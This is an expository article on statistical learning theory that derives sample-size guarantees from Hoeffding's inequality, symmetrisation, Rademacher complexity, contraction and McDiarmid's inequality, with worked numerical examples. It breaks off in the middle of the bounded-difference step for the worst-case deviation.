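# How many samples make learning succeed with high probability: sample sizes from Rademacher complexity and bounded-difference inequalities

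## What is to be guaranteed, and the deviation it allows

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from a finite set of examples works on other cases. The sample complexity of a learning method is the smallest number of training examples it needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. Knowing this number in advance would help people decide how much labelled data to buy. The exact number is rarely available because it depends on the distribution that produces the data, which is usually unknown. However, the theory can give a number that is large enough for any distribution.

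The usual way to prove such a guarantee is to bound the worst-case deviation, which is the largest gap, over all the functions the learner could pick, between average performance on the sample and average performance on the whole population. Symmetrisation bounds the mean size of this gap, and a bounded-difference inequality shows that gaps much above the mean are exponentially unlikely. How large a gap is tolerable depends on the definition of success. The sample size these bounds require grows with the inverse square of the tolerable gap, so a definition that makes the tolerable gap half as large as it needs to be quadruples the required sample size.

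### Risk, empirical risk and the learner's choice

A training example z consists of an input x and a label y, such as an image and the name of what it shows. The learner receives n examples drawn independently from a single distribution, and the cases on which the learned function will later be used come from the same distribution. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, shows how the second condition can fail with the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal, which may do far worse on Twitter although both are in English. The guarantees below do not apply in such a case.

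A loss function ℓ(f, z) scores a function f on one example, with 0 for a perfect result. Under the 0–1 loss a wrong label costs 1 and a right label costs nothing; for numerical predictions the squared error is common. The calculation needs losses that stay inside an interval of known length b, the range. The risk of f is its average loss over the distribution, and the empirical risk is its average loss over the sample:

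R(f) = E ℓ(f, z)

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f, zᵢ)

The learner cares about R and can compute only R̂.

The candidates form a function class F, for instance all linear functions, or all settings of the weights in a given neural network. The empirical risk minimiser f̂ is the function in F with the lowest empirical risk. Write g for the function in F with the lowest risk, the one a learner with full knowledge of the distribution would take. (If no function attains the lowest value, one that comes arbitrarily close will do.)

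### One function fixed in advance

Suppose there is nothing to choose. Somebody writes down f before seeing any data, and the sample serves only to measure it. The n losses are then independent random numbers in an interval of length b, and their mean is R(f). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that their average comes out too low by t or more:

P( R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²/b²)

The lecture notes *Concentration of Measure* contain a full proof, sketched here. Let Zᵢ be the amount by which the i-th loss falls below R(f), and let λ be any positive number. Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential of λ times the average of the Zᵢ, shows that the probability is at most e^(−λt) times the expected value of that exponential. Because the examples are independent, the expected value is a product of n factors, one per example. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(λ²b²/8n²),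 using only the range of the losses. Multiplying these bounds together with e^(−λt) gives exp(−λt + λ²b²/8n), which is smallest at λ = 4nt/b², where it equals the bound above.

Setting the bound equal to a failure probability δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ b² ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

With b = 1, t = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 4.605 divided by 0.005, or 921.03, so 922 examples are enough. The probability that the empirical risk is below the risk by 0.05 or more is then at most 1%. To keep the probability of an error this large in either direction at most 1%, we add the probabilities of the two errors, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and raises the number of examples to 1,060.

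Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance (at most 1/4 for a loss of range 1), would require 10,000 examples for the same two-sided guarantee. Its count grows in proportion to 1/δ, while Hoeffding's grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Under Hoeffding's inequality, going from one failure in a hundred to one in a thousand therefore raises the one-sided count only from 922 to 1,382, whereas halving t to 0.025 instead raises it to 3,685.

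The 1% failure probability is over the random draw of the sample. As Seldin points out, a fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row, and someone who sees only those tosses cannot tell that they are misleading.

### Why the number fails after a choice

Hoeffding's inequality requires losses whose mean is R(f) for an f that does not depend on the sample. The minimiser f̂ can change when one example is replaced, so it does not meet this condition. The inequality therefore does not justify training a model on 922 examples and bounding its risk by its training error plus 0.05.

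Training error is a systematically optimistic estimate of the true risk of f̂. By definition, f̂ has an empirical risk no higher than that of g, and the empirical risk of g is R(g) on average. So the empirical risk of f̂ is at most R(g) on average, while its true risk is never below R(g).

Seldin compares choosing a rule by its training error to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. A poor archer seldom hits the bull's eye, but if enough poor archers try, one of them probably will and be chosen. The effect is large even at n = 922. A rule that predicts two equally likely labels by tossing a coin has risk 1/2, and the chance that its training error falls below 0.45 is about 0.1%, well below the 1% allowed by Hoeffding's inequality. With a thousand such rules using separate coins, the chance that at least one falls below 0.45 is about two in three, and minimising the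 training error selects the rule whose error is lowest by luck.

The problem is easy to fix when F is finite. If F has M members, the probability that at least one has a misleading empirical risk is at most the sum of the M individual probabilities, so it is enough to limit each of these to δ/M. The required sample size becomes b² ln(M/δ)/(2t²). For the thousand coin-tossers, this is 2,303 examples, only two and a half times the number for one function.

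The repair fails when the class is very rich. In one of Seldin's examples, a learner predicts from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample contains n draws, and F contains all 2²ⁿ ways to label the students "even" or "odd". Some function in F always fits the sample perfectly. Its predictions for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, are no better than guesses, so its expected error is at least 1/4. Because ln M grows in proportion to n, the bound on the gap never drops below 0.83, however many students there are.

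*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives an even starker example. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. A classifier stores the training examples, returns their labels on those inputs, and answers +1 on everything else. For every n, its training error is zero and its risk is 1/2. More data does not narrow the gap between them, because the classifier's function class contains a memorising function for every sample.

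*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that Hoeffding's inequality applies to a trained function if the sample used to test it is independent of the sample used to train it. The function is then fixed before the test examples are drawn. So 922 new examples are enough to check a finished model to within 0.05, but the figure is valid only for this kind of test and not for the number of examples needed in training.

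### Three things that "consistent" can mean

The literature on this subject uses the word "consistent" for several kinds of success, often without warning the reader. In *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2008) call an estimate consistent if it agrees with the label of every training example, and they warn that this has nothing to do with the statistical sense of the word. Consistency as perfect fit is a relation between one function and one sample, so anyone who has both can check it.

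In statistics, "consistent" describes how a learning method behaves in the limit of unlimited data. *Statistical Learning Theory* calls a method consistent with respect to F if, for every ε > 0, the probability that R(f̂) exceeds R(g) by more than ε goes to zero as n grows. The method is Bayes-consistent if its risk converges to that of the best classifier of any kind, inside F or out. More data shrinks the estimation error, which is the difference in risk between f̂ and g. It does not change the approximation error, the difference in risk between g and the best classifier of any kind, which depends only on the choice of F. The memorising classifier fits its sample perfectly at every sample size but is not consistent in this statistical sense.

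A further meaning comes from work on groups of classifiers. In *Learning from Heterogeneous Data Based on Social Interactions over Graphs*, Bordignon, Vlaski and colleagues (2021) study a network whose members train separately on their own labelled data and then pool their opinions about a stream of unlabelled observations. They call training consistent if the resulting models lead the network to settle on the correct label as the stream gets longer. This reduces to a condition on the trained models' average outputs under each of the two possible labels. Since the models depend on random training data, the condition holds with some probability, called the probability of consistent learning. The models need not fit their samples perfectly, and some may even be bad, as long as the weighted combination is good enough.

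To derive a sample size, we need an event that either happens or does not happen at a finite n, and a lower bound on its probability. The event could be meeting a condition for correct decisions, or having an excess risk R(f̂) − R(g) of at most ε. Convergence in the limit is not enough by itself, because a method can be consistent in that sense and still need a billion examples.

### From a goal to an allowed deviation

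The two-sided worst-case deviation is

D = sup |R(f) − R̂(f)|

where the supremum (for practical purposes, the maximum) runs over all f in F. If D is small, the empirical risk is close to the risk for every function at once, including whichever one the learner ends up with. That removes the difficulty with choice, because nothing in D refers to the function chosen. The excess risk then obeys a bound that *Statistical Learning Theory* derives by adding and subtracting two empirical risks:

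R(f̂) − R(g) = (R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)) + (R̂(f̂) − R̂(g)) + (R̂(g) − R(g)) ≤ 2D

The middle difference cannot be positive, because f̂ minimises the empirical risk. The other two are gaps between risk and empirical risk for members of F, so neither exceeds D. It follows that an excess risk above ε requires D above ε/2, and

P( R(f̂) − R(g) > ε ) ≤ P( D > ε/2 )

The goal determines the allowed deviation t. For example, someone who wants to come within 0.10 of the best risk in the class can let D be as large as t = 0.05.

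The factor of two is pessimistic. For the excess risk to reach 2D, the sample would have to understate the risk of f̂ by the full worst-case amount and overstate the risk of g by the same amount. But g is a single function, and the distribution determines it before anyone draws a sample. Nobody knows which function it is, which does not matter, since Hoeffding's inequality holds for any fixed function, known or unknown. Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, uses this to split the excess risk differently:

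R(f̂) − R(g) ≤ D₊ + (R̂(g) − R(g)), where D₊ = sup (R(f) − R̂(f))

D₊ is the one-sided worst-case deviation, which counts only the cases in which the sample makes a function look better than it is. Each of the two terms gets a failure probability of δ/2. At n = 10,000, b = 1 and δ = 0.01, the term for g is below 0.0163 with probability at least 99.5%, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the total allowance is 0.10, this leaves about 0.084 for D₊, compared with the 0.05 that the cruder argument left for D. The gain is greatest for rich classes, in which the worst-case deviation is much larger than the deviation of any one function. The term for g has mean zero over samples, so the mean excess risk is at most the mean of D₊, with no factor of two.

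The cruder bound is convenient because t is a fixed number. In the split version, the share that goes to g depends on n, so the allowance and the sample size must be found from the same equation.

Often the risk must be below a **fixed threshold** r, whatever the best function g in the class achieves. Since R(f̂) ≤ R(g) + 2D, it is enough that D stays below (r − R(g))/2. With a threshold of 0.20 and a best risk of 0.10, the allowed deviation t is again 0.05. If R(g) is 0.18, t shrinks to 0.01 and the sample grows by a factor of about 25. If R(g) is above r, no sample size guarantees success, and a different class is needed. Because R(g) is unknown, planning a sample size for a fixed threshold always involves guessing its value.

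After training, the guess is unnecessary because the empirical risk in R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + D₊ can be observed. A learner who observes an empirical risk of 0.12 and has a threshold of 0.20 needs D₊ to be less than 0.08. The inequality holds even though f̂ depends on the sample, because D₊ covers every function in the class. However, the empirical risk is known only after the data are collected, so it can't help the learner decide how much to collect.

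When the labels come from a function in F without noise, the empirical risk minimiser f̂ has zero empirical risk. Koltchinskii and Panchenko observe that its risk is then at most the worst-case deviation. The deviation does not have to be doubled to cover a separate error in estimating the risk of g, so it can take up the whole allowance of 0.10. If the required sample size varies as the inverse square of the allowed deviation, this cuts the sample to a quarter. The argument only needs R̂(f̂) = 0, so it also holds when a class fits noisy labels perfectly. The bound is usually useless in that case, because a class flexible enough to do so tends to have a large worst-case deviation, as the birthday example shows.

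**An optimiser that stops short.** So far f̂ has been an exact minimiser, which real training seldom delivers. Suppose instead that training ends at a function whose empirical risk is within ρ of the lowest in the class. For such a function the middle difference in the decomposition can be as large as ρ, so the excess risk is at most 2D + ρ, and the allowed deviation falls to

t = (ε − ρ)/2

A shortfall of ρ = 0.02 against a goal of ε = 0.10 lowers t from 0.05 to 0.04, and the sample must grow by more than half to compensate. Once ρ reaches ε, no deviation is allowed, and more data cannot restore the guarantee. In practice ρ is hard to know, because it is measured from a minimum that the optimiser did not find. If the loss cannot be negative, ρ is at most the empirical risk reached, though this bound is crude.

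### A running example

A small linear problem will serve for the numbers. Inputs x are vectors of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, and labels y are +1 or −1. The class consists of the functions f(x) = w·x whose weight vector w also has length at most 1, and the sign of w·x is the predicted label. Sutherland works with norm-bounded linear functions of this kind under the logistic loss. The example here takes the hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, which Hu, Bordignon and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Performance of Social Machine Learning Under Limited Data*, write as max(0, 1 − x), with the product of label and output in the place of x. It then clips the loss at 1:

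ℓ(f, z) = min(1, max(0, 1 − y w·x))

The margin y w·x lies between −1 and 1 because neither vector is longer than 1, so without clipping the loss could reach 2. Clipping halves the range to b = 1, which divides the sample size that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a single function by four. The clipped loss is 1 on every misclassified example and never negative on the others. The risk is therefore at least as large as the error rate, and any upper bound on the risk also bounds the error rate.

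Clipping also makes the hinge loss non-convex in w, so an optimiser may get stuck and the shortfall ρ becomes a concern. Standard methods can minimise the unclipped loss to any precision because it is convex. We also cannot assume a perfect fit in this example, since the loss is zero only if the margin equals 1, which happens only when x is exactly w or −w, with the matching label. A data set can be separable with margins around 0.3 and still have an average loss near 0.7.

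The goal is an excess risk of at most 0.10 with 99% confidence. With an exact minimiser and the simple bound, this allows a two-sided deviation of t = 0.05 and a failure probability of δ = 0.01, the same values as in the calculation for one function. But every vector in the unit ball is now a candidate, so the number of candidates M is infinite and ln M can no longer measure the effect of choosing among them. We instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs.

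## Bounding the average worst-case deviation by symmetrisation

We cannot calculate the mean of the worst-case deviation directly, because the deviation contains the risk R(f), which depends on the unknown distribution. Symmetrisation replaces R(f) with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample and then multiplies the losses by random signs. This shows that the mean of the one-sided deviation D₊ is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

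### Matching random signs

Let H be any class of real-valued functions of an example, and let S be a sample of n examples. Toss a fair coin for each example and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H on S is

Rad(H; S) = E_σ sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ)

where the supremum runs over all h in H and E_σ is the average over the coin tosses, with the sample held fixed. The expected Rademacher complexity, or Rademacher complexity for short, also averages over the sample:

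Rad(H) = E Rad(H; S)

The coin tosses are pure noise, so a function fixed before the tosses has zero correlation with them on average. But the supremum is taken after the tosses, and a rich class nearly always contains a function that fits them. For learning, H is the loss class ℓ∘F, which contains the function z ↦ ℓ(f, z) for every f in F.

A small case has two examples, z₁ and z₂, and three classifiers under the 0–1 loss. Classifier f₁ is right on both examples, f₂ is wrong only on z₁, and f₃ is wrong only on z₂. The table lists the sum σ₁ℓ(f, z₁) + σ₂ℓ(f, z₂) for the four equally likely outcomes of the tosses.

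| σ₁, σ₂ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The mean of the last column is 3/4, and dividing by n = 2 gives an empirical complexity of 3/8. Without f₃ it would be 1/4, and with f₁ alone it would be 0. A fourth classifier that is wrong on both examples would raise it to 1/2, the largest value possible for 0–1 losses at any sample size.

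The expected complexity depends on the distribution of examples. Suppose that examples come in two equally common kinds, u and v, and that f₁ is never wrong, f₂ is wrong on every u and f₃ is wrong on every v. Half of all samples of size two contain one example of each kind, and for these the complexity is 3/8. In the other half, both examples are of the same kind, and the same calculation gives 1/4. The expected complexity is the average, 5/16 or 0.3125.

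### The symmetrisation inequality

For every class and every distribution,

E D₊ ≤ 2 Rad(ℓ∘F)

The proof below follows Sutherland. Imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ, independent of the real one and from the same distribution, and write R̂′(f) for the average loss of f on it. Nobody ever collects this "ghost sample". Its only purpose is that the mean of R̂′(f) is R(f), so that

E D₊ = E sup ( E′ R̂′(f) − R̂(f) )

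where E′ averages over the second sample only. Next, move E′ outside the supremum. This can only increase the value, because a function selected separately for each second sample does at least as well as one selected for the average of them all. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.) Therefore

E D₊ ≤ E sup ( R̂′(f) − R̂(f) ) = E sup (1/n) Σᵢ ( ℓ(f, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ) )

Now exchange one pair, say z₃ and z′₃. Both come from the same distribution, independently of all the other examples, so the samples after the exchange are exactly as likely as the samples before it, and the mean stays the same. But the third term of the sum has changed its sign. Since this works for any set of pairs, we can put any pattern of signs in front of the n terms without affecting the mean, and so we can also let coin tosses decide the pattern:

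E sup ( R̂′(f) − R̂(f) ) = E sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ( ℓ(f, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ) )

The last step is to split the sum into a part for each sample and let each part have its own supremum:

E sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ( ℓ(f, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ) ) ≤ E sup (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(f, z′ᵢ) + E sup (1/n) Σᵢ (−σᵢ) ℓ(f, zᵢ)

The negative of a fair random sign is also a fair random sign, and the two samples have the same distribution. Both terms on the right therefore equal Rad(ℓ∘F), which completes the proof. The mean excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is at most E D₊, so it is also at most 2 Rad(ℓ∘F).

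The factor 2 comes entirely from the split. In the example with u and v, D₊ is 1/2 when both examples are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, so its true mean is 0.25. Introducing the second, imaginary sample raises the bound to 0.375, the random signs leave it unchanged, and the split raises it to 0.625, two and a half times the true mean. The split causes most of the excess because it allows one classifier to fit the signs on the real sample and a different one to fit them on the imaginary sample.

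The exchange relies on the examples being independent. Suppose the data were instead a time series in which z₃ resembles its neighbours z₂ and z₄. An example z′₃ from a separate series would not resemble them, so exchanging z₃ and z′₃ would produce less likely samples, and inserting random signs would change the distribution of the differences between the two samples.

The second sample in the proof goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who used it in 1971 to prove that relative frequencies converge uniformly over a class of events. Giné and Zinn introduced random signs to such problems in the 1980s, and for a long time the signs were used only in proofs. According to Koltchinskii and Panchenko, Koltchinskii proposed measuring how well a class can match random signs on the actual data and using the result as a penalty for complex classes. They also report that, in a comparison by Lozano,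 this penalty outperformed both cross-validation and a penalty based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension on a test problem of choosing among classes of intervals. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, then proved risk bounds for general losses, along with rules for deriving the complexity of a composite class, such as decision trees or neural networks, from the complexity of its parts.

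The running example needs a bound on the two-sided deviation D. Hur (2024), in *Empirical Processes*, proves the one-sided inequality for R̂(f) − R(f), so the bound 2 Rad(ℓ∘F) holds for errors in either direction. We can treat the two directions separately and add their failure probabilities at the end. Hur also proves a two-sided inequality, E D ≤ 2 Radᵃᵇˢ(ℓ∘F), where

Radᵃᵇˢ(H) = E sup | (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(zᵢ) |

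The absolute value changes what the complexity measures. A class with a single function has complexity zero without the absolute value, but can have positive complexity with it. For example, if the function has loss 1 on both of two examples, the complexity is 1/2, since the absolute value of the sum is 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The two versions agree if the class is closed under negation, meaning it contains −h whenever it contains h. Linear functions with bounded weights have this property, but loss classes rarely do because losses are not negative.

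### The reverse inequality

An upper bound on E D₊ could in principle be far too high, and a class with a large complexity might still have small deviations. Running the symmetrisation argument backwards (desymmetrisation) rules this out, apart from a correction that shrinks with the sample size. For losses with range b,

E D ≥ ½ Rad(ℓ∘F) − b/(4√n)

To prove the inequality, we write each loss as its mean R(f) plus the remainder ℓ(f, zᵢ) − R(f), and bound the complexity of each part. The means contribute R(f) times the average of the signs. Since R(f) varies by at most b over the class and the average sign is typically about 1/√n away from zero, this part adds at most b/(2√n). In the remainder, we replace R(f) with a loss from a second sample, which can only increase the expected supremum, and remove the signs by exchanging pairs. This leaves the largest difference between the averages on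 the two samples, and the expected value of that difference is at most 2 E D. Hence Rad(ℓ∘F) ≤ 2 E D + b/(2√n), and rearranging gives the inequality.

A class of two functions shows that the correction is necessary. One function has loss 0 on every example and the other has loss b. Their empirical risks always equal their risks, so D is zero. The complexity is still about 0.4b/√n, because the second function attains the supremum when positive signs outnumber negative ones, and the first attains it otherwise.

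If the complexity stays above some positive number as n grows, the correction vanishes and the mean deviation stays above about half that number. Such a class has no uniform guarantee: no amount of data brings the empirical risk close to the risk for all its functions at once. The memorising classifiers of the previous section illustrate this. Since they can produce every pattern of labels on distinct inputs, the complexity of their 0–1 losses is 1/2 at every sample size. At n = 10,000 the reverse inequality gives a mean deviation of at least 0.2475. (The true value is 0.5.)

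Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, state a version that holds with probability 1 − δ. For classifiers with outputs ±1 under the 0–1 loss, D is at least a quarter of the classifiers' complexity, minus a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). The factor of one quarter is consistent with the factor of one half above, because the losses are half as complex as the classifiers.

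Learning can succeed without a uniform guarantee, because such a guarantee covers every function in the class, while a learner needs it only for the function it returns. Gollakota and colleagues point out that when the distribution of the inputs is known, some classes, such as convex sets under a Gaussian distribution, can be learned from fewer examples than a uniform guarantee would take. If the learner must also test whether the inputs follow the assumed distribution, and must succeed whenever the test passes, they prove that a small Rademacher complexity is both sufficient and necessary. If the complexity (with absolute values) is at most ε/5 at sample size m, then m plus a number of order 1/ε² examples are enough to reach excess error ε. If it is still 5ε or more at a sample size M of at least order 1/ε², the learner needs at least order √M examples. Because of the square root, there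 is a wide gap between the two bounds.

To observe something close to the second sample, Bartlett and Mendelson divide the real sample into halves and take the largest difference, over the class, between the averages on the two halves. For functions with values between −1 and 1, the mean of this "maximum discrepancy" lies between Radᵃᵇˢ − 2√(2/n) and 2 Radᵃᵇˢ + 4√(2/n). At n = 10,000 the correction in the upper bound is 0.057, more than the entire deviation of 0.05 allowed in the running example.

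### Contraction: from losses to functions

The symmetrisation bound contains the complexity of the loss class, but the complexity of F itself is usually easier to calculate. The contraction inequality connects them. It applies if the loss depends on f only through the output f(x) and is L-Lipschitz in that output, meaning that a change of the output by some amount changes the loss by at most L times as much. For the clipped hinge loss of the running example L = 1. The squared error has L = 4 if outputs and labels both lie between −1 and 1. A loss that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a margin of width γ has L = 1/γ, so a narrow margin is expensive. Under this condition

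Rad(ℓ∘F; S) ≤ L Rad(F; S)

The proof replaces one loss at a time. Let φ(u) be the loss on z₁ at output u, hold the signs σ₂, …, σₙ fixed, and write A(f) for the signed sum of the other losses. Averaging over the two values of σ₁ gives

½ sup ( φ(f(x₁)) + A(f) ) + ½ sup ( −φ(f*(x₁)) + A(f*) )

where f and f* range over F separately. The difference φ(f(x₁)) − φ(f*(x₁)) is at most L |f(x₁) − f*(x₁)|. Since A(f) + A(f*) does not change when f and f* trade places, we can always name them so that f(x₁) is the larger output, and drop the absolute value. The result is again an average over two values of σ₁, but with L f(x₁) where the loss used to be. Repeating this for the other n − 1 examples proves the inequality.

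The function φ can be different for each example, which is needed because the loss depends on the label as well as the output, and labels vary between examples. *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Optimization in Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (2013) gives the proof for this case. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2023) has a similar result for functions with several outputs, such as a network with one output per class. The factor is then √2 L instead of L, where L is now the Lipschitz constant with respect to the Euclidean distance between output vectors, and each output on each example gets its own random sign.

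**The version with absolute values.** The step in which f and f* trade places fails for Radᵃᵇˢ, because the absolute value can reverse the sign of A(f). A weaker inequality survives:

Radᵃᵇˢ(ℓ∘F) ≤ 2L Radᵃᵇˢ(F), provided that the loss is zero at output zero

Let T(f) be the signed average of the losses. Adding the zero function to F does not change Radᵃᵇˢ(F), so we may assume F contains it. T is zero at the zero function because the loss is zero at output zero, so neither sup T nor sup (−T) can be negative. The supremum of |T| is the larger of the two, so it is at most their sum. They have the same mean, since reversing all the signs turns one into the other. The mean of sup |T| is thus at most twice the mean of sup T, which is at most L Radᵃᵇˢ(F) by the contraction inequality without absolute values.

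The inequality can fail without the condition at zero. The hinge loss is 1 at output zero. If F contains only the zero function, Radᵃᵇˢ(F) = 0, but the loss class contains the constant 1, whose complexity with absolute values is about 0.8/√n. The inequality would then bound a positive number by zero. Subtracting from each loss its value at output zero fixes this. For the hinge loss this value is 1 whichever label is correct, so it cancels in R(f) − R̂(f) and the shift leaves the deviation unchanged. If the value depends on the label, it does not cancel, and the bound must also cover the deviation of the subtracted part. This is one reason the allowance for unlucky samples is about four times as large in Bartlett and Mendelson's general theorem as in their theorem for classifiers.

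### Why some papers have 4L and others 2L

Symmetrisation contributes a factor of 2 and, without absolute values, contraction contributes a factor of L, so the mean deviation is at most 2L Rad(F). With absolute values, contraction contributes 2L and the bound becomes 4L Radᵃᵇˢ(F). For a class closed under negation, the two complexities are equal, so the second bound is twice the first.

Readers cannot always tell from the factor in a published bound which argument produced it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification under Inexact Supervision*, study training data in which each example comes with a set of candidate labels, only some of them correct. They define both complexities, apply the 2L contraction to a shifted loss, and then use closure under negation to write the result without absolute values. Their bound on the deviation contains 4L times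 Rad(F), although a direct proof for a plain average loss would give 2L. Bartlett and Mendelson print 2L, but they define the complexity with 2/n where most later authors use 1/n, so their factor is also 4L in the usual scaling.

| Source | Absolute values | Scaling | Contraction factor | Printed factor | Factor at scaling 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutherland | no | 1/n | L | 2L | 2L |
| Wang and colleagues | yes, removed at the end | 1/n | 2L | 4L | 4L |
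| Bartlett and Mendelson | yes | 2/n | 2L | 2L | 4L |

Citations don't settle the constant either. Wang and colleagues credit the 2L contraction to Theorem 4.12 in Ledoux and Talagrand's 1991 book on probability in Banach spaces. *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* (2014) cites the same theorem for a version without absolute values and without the extra factor of 2. It is safest to look up the definition of the complexity and follow the constant through the proof.

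The 0–1 loss needs separate treatment because it is discontinuous and so not Lipschitz for any L. For classifiers with outputs ±1, it equals (1 − y f(x))/2. The constant 1/2 contributes nothing on average, and −σᵢyᵢ is a fair random sign like σᵢ, so Rad(ℓ∘F) is exactly half of Rad(F). This factor of 1/2 cancels the factor of 2 from symmetrisation, which gives E D₊ ≤ Rad(F). Gollakota and colleagues state the same identity for the complexity with absolute values, but there it is not exact, because the constant no longer averages out and can cause an error of up to 1/(2√n). The correction term in their theorem is large enough to cover this error.

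These constants have a large effect on the sample size. Suppose Rad(F) is at most C/√n with C = 1, L = 1, and the excess risk may be at most 0.10. Wang and colleagues double their 4L to 8L when they pass from the deviation to the excess risk, as in the cruder argument of the previous section. Their complexity term is then 8/√n, and reducing it to 0.10 takes 6,400 examples. With the one-sided deviation and no absolute values, the term is 2/√n, so 400 examples are enough. Neither count includes an allowance for an unlucky sample.

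## From a bound on the average to a probability of success

Symmetrisation bounds the mean of the worst-case deviation over all the samples a learner might draw, but a learner draws only one. Markov's inequality turns a bound on the mean into a bound on a probability, but it requires a large sample to make that probability small. It applies in the running example because D₊ is never negative, since the zero weight vector has loss 1 on every example and so has no deviation. The probability that D₊ reaches 0.05 is therefore at most its mean divided by 0.05. The complexity of the losses is at most 1/√n, as the next section proves, so the mean is at most 2/√n and the probability is at most 40/√n. Reducing this bound to 1% takes 16 million examples.

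We can show that a few thousand examples are enough if we also use the fact that no single example has much influence on D₊. D₊ can be far above its mean only if many examples are misleading in the same direction, which is unlikely when the examples are independent. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that D₊ exceeds its mean by a given amount.

### McDiarmid's inequality

Let Φ be a real-valued function of n independent examples. Suppose that replacing the i-th example, while the others stay as they are, never changes Φ by more than cᵢ. Then for every s > 0

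P( Φ − E Φ ≥ s ) ≤ exp( −2s² / Σᵢ cᵢ² )

Colin McDiarmid published the inequality in 1989. It requires nothing of Φ beyond the bounded differences cᵢ, so Φ may be a supremum over an infinite class, even one that nobody can compute. Barik and Gupta (2025) point out in *McDiarmid's Inequality & Applications* that if Φ is the average of n losses with range b, then every cᵢ is b/n and the result is Hoeffding's inequality. The proof of McDiarmid's inequality below follows theirs.

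**The martingale.** Reveal the examples one at a time, and after each one work out the mean of Φ given what we have seen so far:

Φᵢ = E[ Φ | z₁, …, zᵢ ]

Let Φᵢ be the mean of Φ given the first i examples, so that Φ₀ = E Φ and Φₙ = Φ. The increments Vᵢ = Φᵢ − Φᵢ₋₁ then add up to Φ − E Φ. Each increment has mean zero given the earlier examples, because Φᵢ₋₁ is the average of Φᵢ over the possible values of zᵢ. The sequence Φ₀, …, Φₙ is called a Doob martingale.

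The three classifiers of the previous section are a small example of this. D₊ was 1/2 if both examples were of the same kind, u or v, and 0 otherwise, and its mean was 0.25. Seeing the first example doesn't change the probability that the second will match it, so V₁ = 0. The second example determines D₊, so V₂ is +0.25 if the two match and −0.25 if they don't.

**The range of an increment.** With z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁ fixed, Vᵢ stays within an interval of length cᵢ as zᵢ varies. For each value of zᵢ, Φᵢ is the average of Φ over the examples still to come. Changing zᵢ changes Φ by at most cᵢ for every outcome of those examples, so it changes the average by at most cᵢ too. Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*, identifies this as the step that needs independence, because the examples still to come must have the same distribution whichever value zᵢ takes. If all n examples were copies of one fair coin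 toss, their average would be 0 or 1, always 1/2 away from its mean, even though changing a single entry changes the average by only 1/n.

**Hoeffding's lemma.** If V has mean zero and stays in an interval of length c, then for every λ

E exp(λV) ≤ exp(λ²c²/8)

The first section used this lemma without proof, but the proof is short. Let ψ(λ) be the logarithm of the left-hand side. Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. The second derivative at λ is the variance V would have if we reweighted its probabilities in proportion to exp(λV). The reweighted V still lies in an interval of length c, and any such variable has variance at most c²/4. Integrating this bound twice from 0 gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²c²/8.

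**The exponential moment.** The increments are not independent of each other, so the mean of exp(λ Σ Vᵢ) does not split into a product as it did for Hoeffding's inequality. But we can remove one increment at a time. Given the first n − 1 examples, only Vₙ is still random, and by the lemma the conditional mean of exp(λVₙ) is at most exp(λ²cₙ²/8), a constant that comes out in front. The same step then removes Vₙ₋₁, and so on down to V₁. Together with Markov's inequality this gives, for every λ > 0,

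P( Φ − E Φ ≥ s ) ≤ exp( −λs + λ² Σᵢ cᵢ² / 8 )

The exponent is quadratic in the free parameter λ and smallest at λ = 4s/Σᵢ cᵢ². At this value, its two terms are −4s²/Σᵢ cᵢ² and +2s²/Σᵢ cᵢ², which add up to −2s²/Σᵢ cᵢ², the exponent in the inequality.

The lemma uses the length of the interval containing V, not the largest absolute value of V. For a loss that is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, an increment of the average is either +0.9/n or −0.1/n, so the interval has length 1/n and the largest absolute value is 0.9/n. If we know only that |Vᵢ| ≤ cᵢ, we have to allow for an interval of length 2cᵢ, which makes the exponent a quarter of what it would be for length cᵢ. The proof assistant Isabelle has also checked the theorem and its constants, in *Theory McDiarmid_Inequality*.

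### One example moves the worst-case deviation by at most b/n

To apply the inequality to D₊ = sup (R(f) − R̂(f)), we need to know how far one example can move it. Replace zⱼ with some other example z′. The risk R(f) does not depend on the sample and stays the same. The empirical risk of f changes by (ℓ(f, z′) − ℓ(f, zⱼ))/n, which is at most b/n in size because both losses lie in an interval of length b. So for every f in F

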